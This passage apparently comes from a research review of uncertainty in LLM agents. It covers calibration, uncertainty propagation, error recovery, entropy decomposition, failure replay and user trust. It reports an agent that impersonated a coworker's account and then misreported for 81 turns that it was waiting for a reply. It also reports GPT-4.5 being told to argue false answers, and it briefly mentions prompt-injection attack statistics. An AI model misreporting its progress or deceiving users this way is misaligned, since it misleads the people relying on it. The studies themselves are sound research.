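All four models shifted toward overconfidence as their runs went on, though the late figure for Gemini comes from only 13 statements because most of its runs had ended by then. Both Qwen models started underconfident, so pooling their early and late statements can make them look better calibrated than they were. Suppose an agent states 70% confidence 100 times early in its runs and 100 times late. If 90 of the early statements and 50 of the late ones come from runs that succeed, the pooled success rate is exactly 70%. The agent looks perfectly calibrated, although its confidence was 20 points too low early and 20 points too high late.

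Lin and colleagues adjusted Qwen2.5-32B's stated probabilities with a single formula for all steps. This reduced its overall calibration error from 12.5 to 2.8 points but hardly changed the late overconfidence. A supervisor who relied on the corrected score would have been misled about the runs most likely to need help.

Three of the four models are fairly small, and the strongest one did only the short task, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about the best current agents. The method of checking each part of a run separately applies to any agent.

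### Confidence laundering

Later steps can account for an agent's uncertainty only if it reaches them. Often it doesn't, because one component passes its result to the next in a format that has no place for uncertainty. For example, a search engine takes a query and a booking system takes a date, and neither input shows how certain the agent was.

*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case the agent gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, for an entropy of 0.33 bits. In another it gives them 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, for an entropy of 1.58 bits, close to the maximum for three options. The agent sends the same query both times, and the query doesn't show whether the choice was clear or nearly a tie.

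They use the term "confidence laundering" for what happens when one component turns a tentative choice into a tidy piece of text or data and the next component uses it as an established fact. Another of their examples is the question of where the composer of the soundtrack to *The Dark Knight* was born. The film had two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. If one component reports only that Zimmer composed the soundtrack and was born in Germany, the next component cannot tell that the question was ambiguous.

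A later component can still judge whether the text it receives looks plausible, but it makes this new estimate with less information than the earlier component had. It must reach the same estimate for identical text, whether the earlier component chose that text confidently or in a near-tie. The same problem arises when a transcript drops a "no" or a summary turns "probably 15 mg" into "15 mg".

Human oversight can't fully make up for lost information about uncertainty. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) concluded that once a signal has disappeared between two components, later supervision can't restore it. In their example, an employee asks an office assistant for spending rules whether she can approve a laptop for a contractor, but the passages it retrieves deal mainly with employees. If the software records this gap, it can search again or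 send the draft to a reviewer with a warning. Otherwise, the reviewer sees a well-written draft with no warning.

They also warned that a signal can pass to the next stage but change its meaning. A score that only ranks drafts sensibly may be good enough to decide which ones a reviewer should read first. But it may be unsafe for deciding which drafts to send without review, because that requires the threshold to mean the same thing in every case.

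### Carrying the doubt forward

The obvious remedy is to attach the uncertainty to the result. Shi and colleagues compared three ways of doing this with passing on the answer alone. They used Qwen-1.5B, a very small model that answered questions using web search. They ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. Questions with widely scattered answers counted as uncertain. A second program then tried to identify the uncertain questions from what the first model passed on:

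| What the model passed on | Uncertain question ranked above a certain one |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% |
| Answer and a confidence score | 67% |
| Answer and a written description of the doubt | 79% |
| Answer and data from the model's internal state | 87% |

Guessing would score 50%. A confidence score alone added surprisingly little, perhaps because one number can't show which part of the work was doubtful. Question difficulty was no substitute either, since answers fell into about eight groups on average in each of the easy, medium and hard sets.

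The experiment measured whether uncertainty passed from one stage to the next, not whether the answers were right. If a model is confidently wrong in all 20 runs, it has no uncertainty to pass on. The best method also needs access to the model's internal state, which companies that sell models through an online service generally don't provide. A written description of the uncertainty works with any model and recovered much of the benefit. For example, the health assistant could pass on "15 mg, possibly 50 mg, because the recording was unclear" so that the next step can look for other evidence.

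Passing on doubt is only half of the task, because later steps also have to revise it as evidence arrives. In a November 2026 paper, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*, built a system for this. LProp passes on a list of candidate answers instead of one. Each candidate comes with data from the model's internal state and a share of the total support. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network adjusts the shares. In a simplified form of the update,

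$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i^{\text{old}} \times e^{\Delta_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the support for candidate $i$ and $\Delta_i$ is the network's adjustment.

Suppose the assistant gives "15 mg" a share of 0.55 and "50 mg" a share of 0.45. It then finds a pharmacy record that triples the support for 50 mg relative to 15 mg. The new shares are 0.55/1.90 = 0.29 for 15 mg and 1.35/1.90 = 0.71 for 50 mg, so the assistant changes its answer to 50 mg and keeps 15 mg as an alternative. If the first step had passed on only "15 mg", the next step would have had to treat the record as a contradiction or ignore it.

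The researchers tested LProp with two models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B, on four sets of questions that covered yes-or-no answers, mathematics and facts from several articles. One component saw some private evidence and passed its candidates to another, which also received new public evidence. LProp gave better answers than four other methods in all eight combinations of model and question set, though its lead over the next best ranged from 0.3 to 12 points. It was also the best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, which it did 62% to 85% of the time.

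On average, LProp also processed 61% fewer tokens than AUQ, which keeps written explanations in memory and has the model reflect on them, and 71% fewer than UProp, which samples alternative courses of action. The savings in time or memory use may not be as large.

The extra internal data seems to matter. When Shi and colleagues passed on only the probabilities, or a text summary of up to 128 tokens, the receiving component corrected fewer inherited errors. But they fitted LProp's network separately for each setting, and its stored data can't simply be moved to a different model. The tests also used short, controlled exchanges, so they don't show how well the method would work in an agent that takes 50 actions in unfamiliar software.

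### Agents that repair their mistakes

An early error doesn't always ruin a task, so multiplying the success rates of individual steps can underestimate the chance that the whole task succeeds, even when every rate is accurate.

One reason is that errors cluster in the same runs, so more of the other runs have none. In the household tests, Lin and colleagues counted a step as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. For Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the step success rates predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong steps after 20 steps, but the actual figure was 62%. After 50 steps, the prediction was 14% and the actual figure was 27%.

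Agents can also notice a mistake and undo it, which the product doesn't account for. If each step independently has a 5% chance of an error, the chance that no unrepaired error remains after 20 steps is 36% when the agent repairs nothing and 60% when it repairs half of its errors without using extra steps.

Half is close to the recovery rate that Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Intervene?*, which covers 1,259 recorded runs of agents that used websites and desktop software. The agents made 1,403 errors and recovered from 725 of them (52%) without help, often within a few steps. In one run, an agent looking for a flight typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It detected the mistake one step later and soon reopened the airline's site to continue.

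The recovery rate was 55% on the desktop and browser tasks but 33% on a separate set of web tasks. Different models performed the two sets of tasks. The records of the web tasks also had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some recoveries there.

Recovering from one error also seemed to help agents recover from later errors of the same type and finish the task, although the tasks where agents recovered may just have been easier. Duan and colleagues concluded that outside help should go first to errors an agent is unlikely to fix by itself. Stopping every agent at its first mistake would interrupt many that were about to correct it.

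Mistakes that produce no visible sign are much harder to repair. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether computer-using agents could recover their own failed runs in jobs of more than 60 steps. The strongest agents recovered only 22% to 24% of those runs without a hint, and they never recovered from a planning error. A wrong click usually changes the screen in an obvious way, whereas an agent can follow a bad plan for a long time without seeing an error message. *ASIWorld* (2026), which tested agents in a simulated survival game, found a similar contrast. Most agents eventually recovered when the game rejected an action, but they struggled with long sequences when nothing prompted them.

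An agent may undo an error too late to finish its task. In the household tests, agents returned to their position before the first error in about 60% of the runs that contained one. They completed the task in only 10% of those runs with Qwen3.5-9B and 8% with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with roughly 78% and 71% of the runs without an error (calculated from the published figures). Lin and colleagues attributed the failures to the steps that agents had used up undoing their errors, although harder tasks probably also caused more errors. The agents had stated about 85% confidence in the action that was their first error.

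Agents often have the evidence they need to catch an error but don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The error typically entered about a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. The study covered only failed runs, so it doesn't show how often agents use such evidence successfully.

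Wang and colleagues described an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some software. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply, even though two observations had shown evidence of the mistake. The agent's false assumption that it had contacted Alex passed unchanged from one turn to the next.

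External checks may work better than asking the agent to reconsider. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that carry out long tasks, found more encouraging results when self-correction relied on an external check than when it relied on the model's judgement alone. For example, a rule that compares a message's recipient with the name in the task would have caught the Alex Turner error without estimating confidence.

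Restarting from an earlier point doesn't always fix a failure. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs, and that in 56 the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Restoring an agent's memory also doesn't undo its actions elsewhere, so an agent restored to a point before it made a payment may make that payment again.

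## Can an error be traced to its source?

The right way to fix an error depends on its source. If the assistant misinterpreted "I took two this morning", it should ask the patient what she meant, because a search of the medical literature won't show that. If the model lacks enough information about her lung disease, it should look the information up or refer her to someone who knows more. If the clip slipped on her finger, she should take another reading.

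Lin and colleagues pointed out that a single confidence score doesn't show which remedy to use, because the assistant could be 60% confident for any of these reasons. Statisticians have tried to split the score into parts with different causes. Engineers can instead rerun the system with one part changed and see whether the error goes away.

### Splitting the entropy

The best-known split compares several models that learned from the same data. Suppose a developer trains two versions of the assistant's model on the same records, starting from different random numbers, and each version estimates the probability that a patient needs a doctor. For $M$ versions,

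$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) + D$$

$p_m$ is the probability distribution from version $m$, and $\bar p$ is the average of these distributions. The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average entropy within the versions. The second term, $D$, is the disagreement between the versions, which is the average over versions of $\sum_i p_{m,i}\log_2(p_{m,i}/\bar p_i)$. Researchers usually call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

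| Version 1: needs a doctor | Version 2: needs a doctor | Total entropy (bits) | Average within versions | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

In the first row, both versions have learned that half of such patients need a doctor. More records of the same kind probably won't help, but a new measurement might. In the third row, the two versions make opposite predictions, each with full certainty, so the training data didn't determine the answer and more data might. Because the total entropy is the same in both rows, people wanted to split it into parts.

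The last row shows that the formula can't detect a falsehood that both versions learned, because both terms are close to zero even though the answer is wrong. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives the formula from a more general one with a third term, which measures the gap between the models and reality. Calculating that term generally requires already knowing the truth.

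A more practical problem is that a company usually deploys one model, so there are no other models to compare it with. $D$ is then zero, and the formula attributes all the entropy to chance. If the model has no information about when someone was born, all its uncertainty about the date would count as aleatoric, even though the date is fixed and a search might find it.

Lin and colleagues listed several substitutes, such as training a set of small add-ons for the same model. They also cited 2024 work by Ahdritz and colleagues, in which small programs that read a model's internal signals could distinguish inherently unanswerable questions from those a larger model could answer. A single model may therefore hold some information about the source of its uncertainty that doesn't appear in its output.

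### Objections to the split

Gruber and colleagues objected that the two kinds of uncertainty don't generally add up to the total. They showed this for one of the simplest models, a straight line fitted to data. The prediction interval for a new case extends on either side of the line by

$$t\,\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of outcomes around the line, $h$ reflects how well the data pin down the line near that case, and $t$ sets the confidence level. If $\sigma$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.25, chance alone would give a half-width of $2t$ and estimation error alone would give $1t$, but together they give $2.24t$ instead of $3t$.

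The variances do add up (4 + 1 = 5), but the estimation part is $\sigma^2 h$, which itself depends on the noise $\sigma$. Noisier outcomes make the line harder to estimate, so a high figure for estimation uncertainty may be partly due to noise. The split also changes with the choice of which variables to record, as the die and the unrecorded lung disease showed earlier.

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) lists seven schools of thought about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and shows that some contradict each other. Suppose a model has narrowed the possible explanations to two, that all patients of a certain type need a doctor or that none do. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum of 1 bit if defined as disagreement between the remaining explanations, but close to its minimum if defined as the number of explanations remaining.

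Under the first definition, learning something can increase the measured lack of knowledge. A learner that considers every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely has only about 0.28 bits of disagreement. If evidence then rules out every rate except 0% and 100%, the disagreement rises to 1 bit.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify the error that arises when a model is too simple. If the true relation is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, some error will remain however much data it gets. Some researchers call this error aleatoric because this type of model can't reduce it, and others call it epistemic because a better type could. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in a separate *Position* paper, showed that when a method ignores this kind of bias, it overestimates aleatoric uncertainty and underestimates epistemic uncertainty. A developer who trusted the result might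 conclude that the remaining errors were due to chance and stop looking for a better model.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often measure nearly the same thing. Mucsányi and colleagues, in a 2024 study cited by Kirchhof and colleagues, found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which epistemic estimates are meant to detect.

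The labels are even harder to apply in conversation. When the patient says she "took two", the conversation so far doesn't establish what she meant, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. If the assistant can ask her, the uncertainty is reducible and looks epistemic. Once the assistant stops asking questions, the uncertainty looks aleatoric again. Kirchhof and colleagues took this argument from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who concluded from their work on engineering models that the label shows only which uncertainties the modeller intends to reduce.

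Defining epistemic uncertainty as whatever more training data would remove is also wrong. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty isn't aleatoric, can't be reduced by any amount of the usual data, and disappears after one observation of a different kind. Suppose one of two unlabelled bottles contains a medicine and the other a harmless syrup. No number of records of patients who drank from neither bottle will show which is which, but one laboratory test will. The split formula would class this uncertainty as entirely epistemic, with 1 bit of disagreement over whether the medicine is in the left or right bottle.

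*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) had already raised these doubts, arguing that neither the individual terms nor their sum is suitable for evaluating predictive uncertainty.

Sale and colleagues (2026), quoted by Alamri and colleagues, still think the split is sound and attribute its alleged failures to "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks". The formula is exact because it follows from a basic rule of entropy, so the dispute is only about what its terms mean. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found that the terms can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure but can still help in choosing which data to collect. This fits the earlier result that labelling cases with high epistemic uncertainty improves a model most. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that use, and ask researchers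 to say exactly what they mean by "aleatoric" and "epistemic".

Defenders can therefore claim that the split helps a developer decide what data to collect before the next round of training. It is much less useful for finding out why a patient got bad advice. If the speech recogniser drops a "no", every version of the model receives the same clear but false sentence, so both uncertainty terms may be close to zero.

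### Varying one thing at a time

Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, dropped the two classical kinds and measured three sources separately. They varied one part of the process, kept the others fixed, and looked at how much the answers changed:

- **Input ambiguity:** GPT-5-nano reworded each question in five ways, and the tested model answered each version once.
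- **Knowledge gaps:** Five copies of the model answered the same question. Each copy had a small add-on trained on the same data with a different random seed.
- **Decoding randomness:** One model answered the same question five times, choosing its words partly at random.

In each case they grouped the five answers by meaning and calculated the entropy over the groups, weighted by the probability the model gave to each answer. If all five answers meant the same thing, the entropy was zero.

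They then checked how well each score predicted wrong answers, using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect predictor would get 1, and one no better than chance would get 0.5.

The tests were TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

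| Model and test | Wording | Model copy | Random seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.705 | 0.499 | 0.731 |
| Gemma 3 27B, TriviaQA | 0.761 | 0.498 | 0.636 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 0.518 | 0.598 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 27B, GSM8K | 0.334 | 0.500 | 0.383 |

On the factual questions, changing the wording predicted errors best for Gemma 3 27B, while changing the random seed did so for Llama 3 8B. Comparing model copies predicted errors no better than chance. Tests on smaller Gemma models showed no steady trend with size, although changing the seed worked better for the 1-billion-parameter model and changing the wording worked better for the two largest.

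Combining the two useful scores helped. When changing the wording and changing the random seed both produced little variation, the answer was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 83% when both produced a lot. But 17% is still a substantial error rate for answers where neither score gave much warning.

The maths results were much weaker, and for Gemma the wording and seed scores were below 0.5. If those scores are accurate, Gemma's wrong answers were more stable than its right ones. The low scores could also result from how ties were counted. The printed formula gives no credit when two questions have the same score, whereas the usual convention gives half. If 60% of the questions the model got right and 60% of those it got wrong scored zero, 36% of pairs would tie, and a useless measure would get 0.32 under the printed formula. However, the results for model copies suggest that the software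 followed the usual convention. Nearly identical copies should agree most of the time, which would produce many ties, and the printed formula would then give them scores far below 0.5.

The paper also defines a correct answer inconsistently. In the main text, an answer is correct if it shares enough wording with the reference answer, while in the appendix it must have the same meaning.

Five answers per question are too few to detect rare variation. If a model gives a different answer on 20% of its runs, all five answers will still agree about a third of the time ($0.8^5$ = 0.33), and the question will get a score of zero.

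The knowledge measure has a more basic weakness. The five copies share the same original model, and their add-ons were trained on the same data. If the original never learned a fact, the copies probably lack it too, and all five may give the same wrong answer. The coin-toss result therefore shows that this measure fails, but not that knowledge gaps cause few errors. Weak knowledge could also cause the errors that appear when the wording changes.

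The paper's input ambiguity score measures sensitivity to wording, which may or may not come from ambiguity. One of the paper's examples is the question of which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the United States on 10 December 1993. The question gives the composer, the country and the exact date, so it is hardly ambiguous, but it scored 0.72 because the model's answers changed with the phrasing. Conversely, "I took two this morning" is ambiguous, and five rewordings would all preserve the ambiguity, but a model that always assumed tablets would score zero.

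A better way to test for ambiguity would be to reword the sentence so that each version has only one meaning, such as "I took two tablets" and "I took two readings", and check whether the advice changes. Lin and colleagues cited a 2024 method by Hou and colleagues that works roughly like this.

Taparia and colleagues acknowledged that the three sources overlap, because an ambiguous question can make random choice matter more. It would therefore be wrong to add up the scores and say, for example, that wording caused 60% of an error. They also tested only whether the scores predict errors. They didn't plant errors with known causes to see whether the right score went up, or check whether asking a clarifying question fixed the errors blamed on ambiguity.

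### Deciding when to ask

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) tested whether splitting an agent's uncertainty score in two leads to better actions. At each step, the agent rated its confidence in its next action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request was, from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If the incompleteness rating was 0.5 or higher, the agent had to ask for clarification.

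The agents worked on two sets of tasks, shopping in a simulated web store and moving objects around a simulated household. Matsnev removed details from half the requests. A shopping request might omit the colour, and a household request might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and carried on.

Matsnev compared this method with two others that used a single confidence score per step. Only one of them kept earlier scores and explanations in the agent's history. All three methods let the agent ask for clarification. Five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, attempted 100 tasks with each method in each setting.

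The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete requests) with recall (the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With the split score, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 94% and a recall of 48% on the household tasks, for an F1 of 0.64. The table averages the published results over the five models. Its last row gives calculated results for an agent that always asks.

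| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: right decisions | Household: F1 | Household: right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, kept in history | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Two scores | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always ask | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Agents with two scores did better on average than agents with one in both settings. But on the shopping tasks, agents with two scores made the right decision about whether to ask in only 49% of cases, no better than chance. An agent that always asked would have had a higher F1 there, and almost the same F1 on the household tasks. Only the household results, where 68% of decisions were right, show that the agents could tell incomplete requests from complete ones reasonably well.

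The methods with one score did worse than chance on shopping tasks, so they tended to ask about the wrong requests. A request with many exact details may be harder to satisfy, and an agent with a single score could easily confuse a difficult task with an unclear one. Matsnev split the score to avoid this confusion.

The split may not account for all of the improvement. All the agents had instructions to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous, but those with two scores also had a detailed description of what makes a request incomplete and a reminder to be "meticulous". A fairer comparison would give the same guidance to an agent with one score.

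Asking more questions didn't help the agents finish more tasks. Averaged over all five models and five sets of tasks, including three with no deliberately incomplete requests, success fell from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with two scores. A difference this small could be partly chance, but Matsnev attributed it to agents spending their limited reasoning on judging the request instead of doing the task. Some individual drops were large. DeepSeek's success on the household tasks fell from 54% to 23%, and 41% of its questions there were about requests that were already complete.

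Matsnev also acknowledged that deleting words from a request creates an artificial kind of ambiguity. Real users leave out details for many reasons, such as not caring which colour they get. Matsnev expected that training models to make this distinction would work better than prompting them, and cited a study in which training raised a small model's clarification accuracy from 36.5% to 65.2%.

### Rival lists

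Tracing an error also requires a list of places where it could have started. Lin and colleagues proposed five sources for agents. Two are the classical kinds, aleatoric uncertainty (their example is an underspecified instruction) and epistemic uncertainty (their example is outdated knowledge). The other three are unreliable tools and environments, errors that accumulate over steps, and errors that pass between agents. They matched each source with remedies, such as clarifying an unclear instruction, querying an unreliable tool repeatedly, and returning to an earlier step to fix an accumulated error.

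The table shows where some failures would go in that list, in the fourfold list and in Taparia and colleagues' list of three.

| Failure | Fourfold list | Lin and colleagues | Taparia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The oximeter reads too high | Data acquisition | Tool or environment | No place |
| "I took two" has two meanings | Ambiguous context | Aleatoric | Input ambiguity |
| The transcript drops a "no" | Data transformation | Tool, or accumulated if it affects later steps | No place |
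| The model knows little about lung disease | Output generation | Epistemic | Knowledge gap |
| Random choice decides between close options | Output generation | No clear place | Decoding randomness |
| A second agent repeats the first one's mistake | No place | Between agents | No place |

Only the fourfold list has a separate category for compression, transcription and summaries, which cause many of the errors that later steps can't detect. It has no separate category for the learned model, and none at all for errors that pass between agents. Lin and colleagues noted that agents with similar training may agree because they share the same mistake, so a second agent's agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems.

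The five-source list covers long tasks better but has no clear place for faults in the software that runs a model, such as the ones that affected Claude in 2025. Like the fourfold list, it also sorts uncertainty in two ways at once, by kind ("epistemic") and by where it arises ("between agents"). Uncertainty from one agent's lack of knowledge can therefore belong to both categories once that agent passes a guess to another. For someone investigating a particular failure, a diagram of the actual system is probably more useful than any of these lists, because it shows every point where data passed from one component to another.

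### Replaying the run

Investigators usually start with the log. For the health assistant, a useful log would contain the original oximeter signal, the recording, the transcript, the exact text the model received, and the model's version and settings. But reading logs is slow, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that AI models used as judges can be unreliable on long runs.

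An investigator can also infer a false cause from a log. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) examines a large set of attacks on AI agents. In 84.9% of the runs where the attack succeeded, the malicious content had arrived in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the content that way to begin with, so the first figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous. The paper also cites a study of failures in teams of agents, which found that problems with checking the work often appeared in successful runs too.

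Stronger evidence comes from running the system again with one thing changed. Suppose the assistant wrongly told a patient to rest at home, and an engineer reruns the case 20 times under each of four conditions:

| Condition | Wrong advice in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 18 |
| Correct oximeter reading | 17 |
| Ambiguous phrase clarified | 18 |
| Correct transcript | 3 |

The transcript was clearly the main cause. The first row matters because a model's answers can vary even when nothing is changed. *HPFA* (2026) defines the root cause of a failure as the earliest step whose replacement can lead to a correct result, and *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. If later steps vary at random and an unchanged run succeeds 25% of the time, three replacements that have no effect will still produce at least one success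 58% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reduces this problem by measuring how much a change shifts the whole distribution of outcomes, though its validation used only synthetic cases.

Looking for the earliest step that could have been changed to prevent the failure can also lead us to blame the wrong step. If the assistant had opened by asking the patient to type her symptoms, it would have avoided the transcription error, so we would blame its first step even though that step contained no mistake.

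Changing one thing at a time fails when two faults are each enough to cause the error. If both the reading and the transcript wrongly suggest that the patient is well, correcting either one alone may leave the advice unchanged. The engineer then has to test combinations. Four stages, each original or corrected, give 16 combinations, so running each combination 20 times takes 320 runs. *Causal Agent Replay* uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages the effect of a change over different combinations of the others.

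A replay must also restore the original conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then continued from each with a fixed script instead of a model. Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the position of the random number generator. When the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. The final grades were the same in every condition, so comparing only the outcomes would not have revealed the problem.

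Exact replay may be impossible when a model runs on another company's servers, where other users' requests can affect the arithmetic. An engineer can still compare how often the error occurs over many runs, as in the table above. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommended that researchers measure and report how closely restored runs match the original before drawing conclusions from them. They found no such measurements reported for any of the earlier replay methods they reviewed.

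A clinic can also test each component separately, without restoring a whole run. It can check the oximeter against blood samples and transcripts against what a careful listener hears, and give the model cases where every input is known to be right. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cited a similar test called ChainSWE, in which coding agents fixed a series of bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they continued from earlier repairs, so the drop came from problems those repairs had left in the code.

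Components that pass their own tests can still fail together, for example when a model tested on perfect transcripts receives transcripts with errors. Component tests are therefore best for narrowing the search, and replaying the full system can then confirm the cause.

Both methods need a correct version of whatever they replace or check. Someone can listen to a saved recording again a month later, and the patient may remember what she meant by "two", but nobody can measure what her oxygen was that afternoon. If the clinic suspects that reading, the best it can do is test the same oximeter on her now and estimate how far off the reading probably was.

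## Does erratic behaviour make users trust a system less?

The claim that erratic behaviour undermines trust combines three others. The first is that people trust a system less after seeing it make mistakes, which experiments support when people can tell that a mistake has happened. The second is that people trust a system less when its answers vary, but the evidence for this is weaker. The third is that people stop following a system's advice once they trust it less, but people often keep following advice from systems they say they distrust.

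### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it, even when it did better than they did. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues (2019) described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people lean heavily on a computer's advice.

The two findings needn't conflict, because people's willingness to follow a computer's advice may depend on whether they have seen it fail. Someone may follow the advice because they expect the computer to be right, then stop when they find out that it makes mistakes.

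Much of the earlier research used advice in a fixed format, such as a number or a choice between two options. A chatbot can also argue for its answer, which might make its mistakes easier or harder to notice.

### Advisers that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how people respond to a chatbot's track record. Participants answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. For example, they had to say when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10 (the answer is day 9). The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got only 47% right.

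Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" by text message, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false statements. On the first four questions, its assigned answers were always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it argued against the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others got no feedback.

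| Experiment | Participants | Feedback | Switched: adviser always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 123 students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | 128 students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, conversations | 106 students | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, conversations | 97 students | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | 140 adults | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human adviser | 123 adults | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

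With feedback, people relied much less on an adviser that had been wrong, but without feedback, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference to how much they relied on it. The difference between 38% and 48% in the third experiment is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people preferred the worse adviser.

The percentages differ between experiments partly because the last question also differed. In the first two experiments, it was one that the participant felt least sure about, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers by chance. In the third, it was the question that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so everyone who switched gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

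In the third experiment, some groups saw only a one-line message stating an answer instead of having a conversation. In these groups 17% of people switched, compared with 42% in the conversations. Feedback had a similar effect, with 25% following a message from a source that had been right and 6% following one from a source that had been wrong. People seem to learn a source's track record similarly whether or not they can talk to it.

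Trust in the AI adviser started high. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5, 83% of participants who disagreed with it on the first question switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. A perfect record raised the AI's figure only to 90% by the last question, a difference that could be due to chance. That comparison is slightly unfair, because the adviser was arguing for the correct answer more often on the first question than on the last. An analysis that allowed for this found a larger rise, from 74% to 90%. Even so, a record of being right half the time lowered the figure by more than a perfect record raised it.

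When people without feedback disagreed with the adviser on the first four questions of the second experiment, they accepted 83% of its answers if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong. Many therefore resisted false claims, but they trusted the adviser just as much on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggested that these participants were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

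An adviser that is always wrong is inaccurate but not erratic. If there are two possible answers, anyone who notices the pattern can find the right one by choosing the other. The half-right adviser is closer to erratic, because participants couldn't predict which of its answers would be false. With feedback, its record lost it 35 points in the fourth experiment and 15 in the first, although the smaller difference could be due to chance. But it discussed each question only once, so participants never saw it change its answer to the same question.

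The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth used American adults recruited online. Participants earned no money for right answers, and each had only five short conversations in one sitting. A patient with chest pain has more reason to be careful than these participants did, and someone who has used a chatbot for two years has seen far more of its mistakes.

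### Answers that contradict themselves

A user can sometimes detect a fault without knowing the right answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied explanations that contradicted the answer they were meant to support. In one example, the answer was that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half.

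In one experiment, 308 American adults answered eight difficult factual questions, each accompanied by an answer from a fictitious chatbot. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants agreed with the wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, but only 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Their accuracy on these questions rose from 16.7% to 30.3%.

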